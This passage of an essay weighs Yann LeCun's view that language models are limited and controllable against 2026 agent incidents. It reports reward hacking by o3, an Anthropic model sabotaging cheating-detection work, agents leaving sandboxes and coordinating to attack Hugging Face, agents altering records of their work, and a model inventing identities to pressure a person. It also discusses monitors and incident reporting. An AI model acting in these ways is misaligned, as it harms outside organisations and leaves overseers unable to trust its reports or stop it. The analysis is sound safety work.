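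According to Digital Watch, LeCun also argues that language models can't think for longer about harder questions because they use a fixed amount of computation for every response. The amount is actually fixed for each token, so a model does more computation when it writes out pages of reasoning before it answers. Developers have trained models to do this since late 2024.

LeCun objects that AI agents act without knowing what will happen next. At Davos in 2026 he argued that a system can't plan if it doesn't know what its actions will lead to, as The Indian Express' *‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun calls AGI overrated* reports. In April 2026, talking about products that companies already sell, he said that almost no agents could predict the results of their actions and that acting without such predictions "might be dangerous", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses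 a new approach to AI* (2026).

### The error formula

LeCun's best-known argument against language models is a short calculation from his Harvard slides. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and the model can never get back. If the errors are independent, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

If each token independently has a 1% chance of making an answer wrong, a 100-token answer has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of being correct. At 1,000 tokens, which is less than two pages of text, the chance is about 0.004%. LeCun concluded that autoregressive language models were "doomed".

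The formula also applies to safety if "correct" means "within the rules". An agent with a one in 10,000 chance of breaking a rule at each step would have a 63% chance of breaking at least one rule over 10,000 steps.

Language models do write many correct pages, so the chance of a fatal error can't be anywhere near 1% per token. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that the formula fails because most tokens hardly matter. Once a model has written "the United States of", the next word is almost certain. They cite research in which only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depended strongly on distant context, and call these the key tokens. If k of the n tokens are key, the formula becomes

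P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where e_key and e_non are the error rates for key tokens and for the rest. If 9 tokens in 100 are key, each has a 1% chance of error and the others are almost always right, the chance of a correct answer rises from 37% to about 91%. Arbuzov and colleagues also suggest that k grows more slowly than n, because even a book depends on a limited number of important decisions. They admit that nobody has measured all of these quantities on a single test, so their formula is an informed guess about the pattern.

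A model may also notice a mistake and fix it. If it catches a fraction c of its errors in time, the chance of success is

(1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ.

With e at 1% and c at 90%, 100 steps succeed 90% of the time, compared with 37% without correction. Over 1,000 steps, the chance falls to 37% again. Correction at a constant rate lets the model take ten times as many steps before it reaches the same risk, but the risk still grows with each step.

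Developers can also have a model answer the same question several times and take the most common answer. Arbuzov and colleagues report that this raised one model's score on a set of school maths problems by 17.9 percentage points. The method helps when the attempts contain different mistakes, but not when the model lacks a fact and gets it wrong every time.

Dependence between errors can also make things worse. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) found that errors did accumulate in the language models of its time. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a rough model of how this could happen. An error stays in the text that the model reads before it writes the next step, so it raises the chance of another. If a clean step fails with probability q and earlier errors add to this with strength c_ctx, the failure rate at step t is about

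q × (1 + c_ctx)ᵗ⁻¹.

With q at 1% and c_ctx at 0.01, the rate at step 100 is about 2.7%. The equation is only an illustration, since the paper does not fit it to data. The effect reduces the chance of recovering but leaves the chance of a flawless run unchanged, because it begins only after something has gone wrong.

Models also seem to miss errors in their own writing that they reliably fix when somebody else appears to have made them, according to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026). Adding the word "Wait" to the text reduced this blind spot by 89.3%, which counts against LeCun's claim that only a major redesign would help. However, *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) treats early errors that a model can't take back as the main structural weakness of autoregressive generation.

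### What long tasks say about it

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's 50% *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. If the model has the same chance of failing in every minute's worth of that work, LeCun's formula converts each horizon into an error rate.

| Model and release date | 50% time horizon | Implied chance of failure per minute of human work |
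|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 18% |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 214 minutes | 0.32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 12 hours | 0.10% |

The first two horizons come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, too little to matter here. In May 2026 it put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it considers figures above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. In January, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled about every three months since 2024. Later estimates put the doubling time at about four months.

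These results partly support LeCun, because models fail more often on longer tasks, in something like the way he described. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that METR's early data roughly fitted a constant chance of failure per minute, which is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. If the fit were exact, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time would be about a third of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. In METR's first measurements of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it was about a quarter, 15 minutes compared with 59.

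But e has fallen by a factor of about 200 in three years, and LeCun had said that developers could not fix the problem without a major redesign. He could answer that they did redesign the models. Today's agents write out their reasoning, run their own programs and see the results, and he told Manyika that systems that generate many answers and select the best are "no longer pure LLMs". That is a fair defence of the formula, but if today's agents are a new design, his claim that pure language models are uncontrollable may not apply to them, and he would need a separate argument about whether they are controllable.

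METR's tasks are also unusually easy to mark, because most involve software and a program can check whether the work succeeded. LeCun also told Manyika that a system can rate itself if its outputs are programs or proofs, but that otherwise a person usually has to judge. This matters for safety because developers can easily score whether an agent finished its job, but not whether it stayed within limits that nobody wrote down, which is much harder to score. Its error rate at the job could therefore fall quickly while the rate at which it breaks those limits falls slowly or not at all.

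### Whether limited machines can be dangerous

LeCun grants that language models are useful. At the VivaTech conference in Paris in 2026, he called them superhuman at translation and at some coding, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. At another conference that year, he said they could pass the bar exam but were "completely useless" with real signals, such as industrial sensor data (French Tech Journal, *LeCun at RAISE*, 2026). He thinks this is why there are still no household robots.

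Even if LeCun is right about all of this, a machine that can't clear a dinner table could still break into a bank's computer network, because such networks consist of code and text. LeCun thinks text suits language models because it has a finite set of possible symbols, and program code does too. Language models are therefore likely to be strongest in a field where they can do serious damage without understanding how physical objects behave.

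Test results support this. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute estimated would take a person about 20 hours. It was the first model to complete the whole attack, and it did so in 3 of 10 attempts. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result doesn't show that the model could defeat a well-guarded one. The institute found in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that the newest models were ahead of the trend it had measured earlier.

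These abilities are far from enough to kill everyone, and LeCun may still be right that language models will never reach human-level intelligence. But his reconciliation depends on a different claim, that systems below human level in some respects can't be dangerous on a large scale, and he has given little evidence for it.

According to Xataka's *Yann LeCun, padrino de la IA*, LeCun argued at VivaTech that today's AI spreads existing knowledge but doesn't yet create any, and he compared blocking an AI tool as too dangerous to medieval obscurantism. The comparison is persuasive for a chatbot that answers questions from an encyclopedia, but less so for a program that finds security flaws nobody knew about. Xataka also notes that tests by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and others had found the AI model Mythos very capable at cybersecurity.

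### Models that exploit their rewards

Russell's coffee robot example was a calculation, and it did not show whether trained models would exploit a badly written objective. Researchers have since watched language models do this. They call it *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without doing what the people who set the task wanted.

In June 2025 METR described how OpenAI's o3 model behaved in tests of AI research skills. In one test, o3 had to make a program run faster. It searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring program had already computed, returned that answer and disabled part of the timing system. METR found such behaviour in about 30% of o3's runs on the research tasks, but in fewer than 1% on a broader set of software tasks. One likely reason is that o3 could see how the research tasks would be scored.

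METR later asked o3 ten times whether this was what the user had wanted, and it answered no every time. So o3 could distinguish getting a high score from doing what the user asked, but its training had apparently rewarded the score. A better understanding of what people want would not have been enough to prevent this.

Researchers at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model that learns to cheat in training can also start to misbehave in ways that nobody rewarded. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks where cheating worked. When they asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in about 12% of runs. After further training on ordinary conversations, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved in many agent tasks.

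That last result supports LeCun's objection to fine-tuning, since the training fixed the model's behavior in the situations it covered but not in others. But the researchers also found a simple remedy. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks, it still cheated but mostly stopped misbehaving elsewhere. This could encourage an engineer, because the team found a fault in a controlled setting and reduced it. They had also made the fault more likely by supplying the documents and choosing tasks with known loopholes, so the 12% isn't an estimate for models on sale.

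In October 2026 LeCun gave a different account of misbehaving agents. He told Forlini that "those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed "leaky" sandboxes for that year's break-ins. If "asked" means what the scoring program rewards, he is probably right, but then he has described the specification problem, because people asked for a high score when they wanted something else. If it means what the user intended, o3's own answers to METR contradict him in at least some cases. His point about the sandboxes is stronger, because a badly written reward does less harm when the agent can't reach anything important.

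Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised language models for as long as LeCun has, drew a very different conclusion from the same incidents. Marcus (2026) argued in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* that companies should withdraw such agents until they can fix them, as they would a car with defective brakes. Both think these systems are unreliable, but Marcus worries about what they can already do, whereas LeCun infers from their unreliability that they won't advance much further.

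### The dilemma

If language models become dangerous first, people will have to control a design that LeCun considers uncontrollable. If they don't, his reassurance depends on machines that nobody has built yet. The engineering argument as it stands doesn't give much confidence in either case, though LeCun has replies to both.

If language models become dangerous first, LeCun could say that people will control them from outside, with better sandboxes and tighter permissions. His October answer implies this, and Narayanan and Kapoor would agree. But outside control is no longer safety by design, and companies want to sell agents that can work outside a sandbox. An agent that books travel or repairs a company's software needs access to the outside world, and each permission gives it another way to do harm.

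LeCun could also say that by "not controllable" he meant only that nobody can guarantee a language model's behaviour. Developers could still make its failures rarer every year, and he doesn't expect a mathematical proof of safety for any AI. This reading fits the evidence better than the claim that language models are doomed, but it removes his main reason for treating them as a special case, and so the main safety argument for switching to his design.

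On the stronger reading, language models are a design that no amount of refinement will make safe. Hydrogen airships were such a design. German builders improved them for more than 30 years, but passengers still travelled under an enormous volume of flammable gas. After the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937, killing 36 people, commercial passenger flights in hydrogen airships ended, and aeroplanes soon took over the long routes. An industry can therefore abandon a faulty design, but in this case it took a disaster, and a replacement was nearly ready. Language models would also be expensive to abandon. LeCun said at Brown that the industry had invested hundreds of billions of dollars expecting them to reach human-level intelligence.

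If language models stay harmless and LeCun's design takes over, his guardrails might work as he hopes, but the evidence for them so far comes from video games and robot arms that move cups. At Brown he still thought that even getting onto a good path to human-level intelligence might take five years. By that estimate, most agents in use will probably be language models for at least that long. Even if their time horizon doubled only once a year, it would grow from 16 hours to about 500 in five years, or three months of full-time work. This calculation is not a forecast, but it shows how much would have to change for these systems to stay as limited as LeCun expects.

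Meta's own Muse models are language models, so Zuckerberg can't defend them by pointing to a safer design that another company is still developing.

The dangerous system might also be a mixture in which a language model proposes plans, a world model predicts their results, and a third component rejects plans that break a rule. This would ease the dilemma, because the third component would be the kind of guardrail LeCun wants, and builders could add it without discarding today's models. The mixture would also be able to plan, which LeCun says language models cannot do. It could therefore become dangerous sooner than any of its parts alone, so builders would need the guardrail to work before they connected the rest.

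### Which design gets there first

In a podcast published on 15 May 2026, LeCun discussed why he thinks language models are a dead end, according to Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026). He also predicted that the industry would recognise the change of direction by early 2027, according to the episode description reposted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*. The prediction is useful because it can soon be tested. But even if it came true, companies might switch to world models because they want better robots, while language models remained better at hacking.

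A more direct test would start with a published list of dangerous abilities. It might include an AI system's ability to break into a defended network without help, or to copy itself to other computers and stay there after people try to remove it. An independent body would run the strongest language-model agents and the strongest world-model planners through the same tests every few months, and would set the pass marks before seeing any results.

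For mixed systems, the testers would replace one component at a time with a weaker one. If the attacks failed with a weaker language model but still succeeded with a weaker world model, the dangerous ability would come from the language model, whatever the company called its product.

The testers would also need to record how often each system broke its limits at a given level of ability. LeCun's position would look strongest if world-model planners caught up with language models while breaking fewer limits. If language models passed the dangerous tests first but broke their limits less often with each generation, he would have been wrong about which machines matter and wrong that nobody can control them. It would be bad if a language model passed those tests first and still broke its limits as often as its predecessors, because people would need his safer design immediately and it might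 still be years away.

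## Whether AI's failures so far have been caught and corrected

The AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026 were language models, the design that LeCun trusts least. The break-ins were also the first real test of his larger argument that people will find and repair AI's faults while the damage is still small.

The damage was small, but companies often noticed it late or took months to disclose it. Outsiders found some of it first, and OpenAI's first repair lasted about a day.

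### The break-in at Hugging Face

The company Hugging Face stores AI models and data for other developers. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. To measure the models' full abilities, it had also turned off some safeguards that are present in the versions its customers use.

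The trouble had started two months earlier. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in training had found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were doing both. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 4 July the agents overloaded an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline the next day, closed the gaps it had found, and restarted the tests on 7 July.

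By 8 July agents had found another way onto the internet. Over the next five days about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents gained control of some of the company's servers and copied a limited amount of private data.

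Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI noticed strange activity on its network on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its part on 21 July. OpenAI stopped the tests, cut off the agents' internet access and, by 25 July, had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. It later paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks for rewards) for two weeks on the models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August.

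### The other break-ins

Four other cases came to light between July and September. The table draws mainly on the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), which ends on 23 October. A dash marks a date missing from the timeline.

| Incident | Event | Discovery | Disclosure | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face's systems | 11–13 July | By 16 July (Hugging Face), 20 July (OpenAI) | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) | From 20 July |
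| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | – | 24 September | – |
| Anthropic models enter three organisations' systems | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | – |
| A Meta model enters another company's systems | – | – | 5 August | – |
| Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems | May | – | 18 September | – |

The Medicare portal held only totals for health spending and drug subsidies, and the Australian government said that the agent had reached no personal information. But the public learned of the break-in 98 days later, from the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, who complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. Google's case became public after at least 110 days, and Google confirmed it only after The Wall Street Journal asked. Without knowing when a company discovered a break-in, it is hard to tell whether it was slow to notice or slow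 to admit it, and the two faults need different remedies.

Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. The same outside firm, Irregular, ran the tests in which Meta's and Google's models broke into other companies. Irregular said that Meta's case involved a problem Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. When AI companies share a contractor, a single mistake can affect several of them at once, but fixing it can also protect them all.

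### Whether the repairs held

OpenAI's agents got onto the internet without permission at least three times. The third time, on 20 September, an agent contacted an outside chatbot during a training run. The response times Mint reported are for this third case.

| Where the agents were working | Internet access began | First warning | OpenAI stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and tests in spring | 26 May | Late May | 5 July |
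| Tests in July | 8 July | 19 July | 20 July |
| A training run in September | 20 September | After 15 minutes | After about two and a half hours |

OpenAI's repairs did not eliminate the fault, but the time it took to stop the agents fell from 40 days to 12 days and then to a few hours, which is the kind of learning LeCun expects. The total damage is roughly the rate of damage multiplied by the time people take to stop it, and that time fell by a factor of more than 100 between July and September.

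The improvement may still be too small. In August OpenAI told its staff to pause any activity that set off a severe alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If the September alert counted as severe, the staff missed that target by about two hours. A delay of that length is safe only if an agent needs longer to do serious harm. After the September case OpenAI paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models and delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

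Anthropic had trouble after its first disclosure too. On 31 August it announced that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. But Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, reports that during August one of Anthropic's test models submitted 19 visa applications through a public form on the US State Department's website, after submitting one in May. The department processed none of them. In July, another Anthropic model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, which was marked as spam. Neither model had to break through any security, so strengthening the security around the tests alone would not have prevented either incident.

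A case Anthropic disclosed on 23 October raises more doubt about whether people can correct an agent once it has started. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 invented identities to press a real person into approving harmful software. Anthropic found it very difficult to turn the model away from the attack, even after telling it that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people. The company says its newer models are less likely to behave this way.

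### LeCun's explanation

LeCun finds none of this alarming. He told Forlini that the incidents came from poor human oversight and system design, and that many AI laboratories don't understand cybersecurity. He called their sandboxes "horribly designed". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, had also held OpenAI's management responsible.

Much of the evidence supports him. When OpenAI later ran the same kind of test with the software and instructions that ChatGPT's users get, the models' tendency to attack the surrounding computers fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also had a system that monitors a model's written reasoning, but it was not running during the original tests. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that, according to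 the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning, "internal safeguards have not been deployed" in many cases.

A rough calculation shows how much such safeguards can help. Suppose each agent has one chance in 5,000 of breaking out, independently of the others. With 10,000 agents, the chance that at least one breaks out is

1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^10,000 ≈ 86%.

If safeguards make each agent 100 times less likely to break out, the chance that at least one does falls to about 2%, but with a million agents it returns to 86%. In July the agents were also sharing what they found, so one agent's discovery could help hundreds of others. Safeguards therefore have to improve as companies run more agents, even if the agents themselves don't change.

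OpenAI's estimate about its monitoring may also be too favourable. The company used what it learned from the break-in to improve how it detects this kind of behaviour, and a monitor that recognises a known incident may still miss an unfamiliar one.

LeCun's explanation also weakens his case. In 2016 he wrote that an AI takeover would require many stupid mistakes at once, implying that it was very unlikely. The Hugging Face break-in was nothing like a takeover, but it involved many mistakes at once. OpenAI ran the tests with fewer safeguards and without its monitor, gave supposedly isolated agents a service they could all write to, and failed to act on warnings in May and June. These mistakes all came from the company's assumption that agents in a closed test could do little harm. If the leading laboratories understand security as poorly as LeCun claims, their competence is a weak reason to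 expect them to avoid worse accidents.

### What the agents had been asked to do

LeCun also told Forlini that the agents had done exactly what people asked. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's investigation, partly agrees. He said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously, according to Fortune (2026).

The agents' lack of malice doesn't mean they followed instructions. OpenAI wanted them to solve each task by exploiting a particular weakness in a test program, but its scoring software checked only whether they produced the right answer. The agents wrongly believed it would also check how they had found the answer.

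This mistaken belief led to much of what followed. METR found that within hours the agents had a way to work out the expected answers, which would probably have been enough to pass. But they carried on for days, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. So they were not doing what OpenAI wanted or what its software rewarded. Some recognised this. One wrote before the attack that its instructions were to exploit the test target, "not external HF" (Hugging Face).

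The specification problem therefore had a second gap here, between the written objective and the agents' understanding of it, which even a perfectly written objective would not have closed. LeCun could fairly answer that this is a fault of language models. His own design would have a hard-wired objective, so it would not have to guess how people would score it.

The agents also had no good way to give up. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these were impossible. Of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board, 93% came from this group. OpenAI now plans to reward agents for recognising a broken task and stopping.

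Setting that reward is harder than it sounds. Suppose an agent gets 1 for a passing answer, and expects to earn h from honest work, c from cheating and s from stopping. To make it work honestly on tasks it can solve, and stop on tasks it can't, the developers need

c < s < h.

If honest work on a difficult task succeeds 40% of the time and cheating succeeds 10% of the time, a reward of 0.2 for stopping can prevent cheating without making the agent give up on honest work. If honest work succeeds only 5% of the time, no reward for stopping works, because any reward large enough to prevent cheating also makes the agent give up on tasks it might have solved. The developers then have to make cheating less rewarding. They could also reward stopping only on impossible tasks, but METR notes that it isn't always easy to tell which tasks are impossible.

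Rewards for stopping would not have fixed another fault. One agent hesitated because it had no permission to attack a real company, but it went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board, which it treated as authorisation. LeCun wants submission to humans as a guardrail, but that works only if the machine can tell whether an order comes from a person with the right to give it.

A better sandbox would have prevented the harm to Hugging Face without correcting any of this behaviour. OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

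### The case for a slower pace

Others took the incidents as a reason to slow down. In September Dario Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards, according to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026). Business Today's *AI safety warning* reports that he thought slowing down for even a year or two would give researchers valuable time to improve testing and security. LeCun called Amodei "deluded" and blamed such fears partly on effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI, but a movement's influence on someone's beliefs is not evidence about whether they are true.

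In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the people who investigated the attack called it a major warning that "might be the last one we get". METR's findings suggest how later warnings could disappear. Agents researched ways to alter the records of their own work, and METR found small successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it checked. Learning by trial and error requires accurate records of errors, and more capable agents may be better at falsifying those records.

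Egan writes in *Godfather of AI* that Geoffrey Hinton also expects AI to become harder to control as it gets smarter. But according to the International AI Safety Report, an expert review published in early 2026, AI systems showed only early signs of the abilities they would need to escape human control. The incidents since then make those signs more worrying, but they don't support a date as precise as Amodei's.

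A pause helps only if people use it to find the cause of a failure. OpenAI stopped its tests for about two days in early July, but its security leaders did not understand how the agents had been communicating, so the agents soon started communicating again. A longer pause might have helped, but so might better information sharing inside the company, since another team had seen the warning signs in May.

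LeCun and Amodei disagree about whether companies will take the necessary precautions before their agents can do much greater harm, though they could agree on whether the July break-in was preventable. OpenAI's faster response in September supports LeCun's view, but the fact that the fault recurred supports Amodei's.

### Reports, audits and investigators

In older industries, regulators take part in this kind of learning rather than leaving it to the company that had the accident. An American nuclear plant must notify its regulator within an hour of declaring an emergency, and the regulator stations its own inspectors at the plants. Drug makers must report serious and unexpected side effects within 15 days.

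The law requires much less of AI companies.

| Law | Applies from | Deadline for reporting incidents | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | Not required |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Not required |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Not required |

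These duties fall on the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and the definitions of an incident are narrow. In California, a loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. Deception can count, but only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The EU's definition covers serious harm to people, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. A brief intrusion into a portal of health statistics might not meet either definition. The EU's rules apply to models that companies put on the market, so it is unclear how far they cover an internal research model like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

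These laws would therefore miss many near misses, which are the failures that people can learn from most cheaply.

The White House went further on 9 October, after Anthropic's disclosure about government websites, and said that AI companies had to report and fix security incidents. It named no penalty for refusing. Marcus dismissed the demand for disclosure, comparing it to asking criminals to file monthly reports on their own crimes. A week after the White House statement, Jay Clayton, who heads the government's AI task force, was still considering mandatory reporting rules, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). His recommendations are due by early February 2027.

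The task force has since urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news page from the software vendor Emergent. Aviation offers a precedent. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, which gives them a reason to admit mistakes that nobody else noticed. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. A similar rule for AI could protect a company that reports a near miss without excusing a break-in.

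METR's investigation came closest to the independent inquiries that follow air crashes, but it depended on OpenAI's cooperation. Three investigators spent six days at the company. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, which left out the first warnings in May, and it could remove confidential information from their report. The investigators did not examine OpenAI's repairs. METR took no payment, but it accepted computing credits and used about $400,000 worth.

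The investigators also admitted that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting them in had affected some of their judgements about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. Air-crash investigators have less reason to worry about this, because the law gives them access to the wreckage regardless of what the manufacturer thought of their last report.

METR wants companies to systematically log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Amodei's plan would place outside reviewers inside companies and let them publish what they find. Anthropic has committed to this, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same. Both commitments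 are voluntary, so either company could withdraw its commitment after an embarrassing report.

### The record that would favour each side

The number of incidents that companies report over the next few years will be hard to interpret. It may rise because agents are behaving worse or because people are looking harder, and it may fall because agents have learned to avoid detection.

An outside team could reduce this uncertainty by staging harmless incidents without warning the staff who monitor the agents. If the staff noticed 45 of 50 staged incidents and also found 18 real ones, the total number of real incidents would be about 20. If they noticed only 10 staged incidents and found the same 18 real ones, the total would be about 90. These estimates are reliable only if real incidents are as easy to notice as staged ones, so the team would have to make some of the staged incidents hard to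 notice.

LeCun's view would gain support if companies usually found incidents before the victims did and stopped them within minutes, and if faults they fixed in one model rarely returned in the next. This would have to continue as agents became more capable and numerous. His view would also gain support if most of the remaining failures came from companies neglecting known precautions, and if companies then stopped neglecting them.

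The case for slowing down would become much stronger if faults kept returning after serious attempts to repair them, if agents began to do damage faster than anyone could respond, or if investigators increasingly found that agents had altered the records. A single large incident that people could not contain would outweigh years of small, contained ones.
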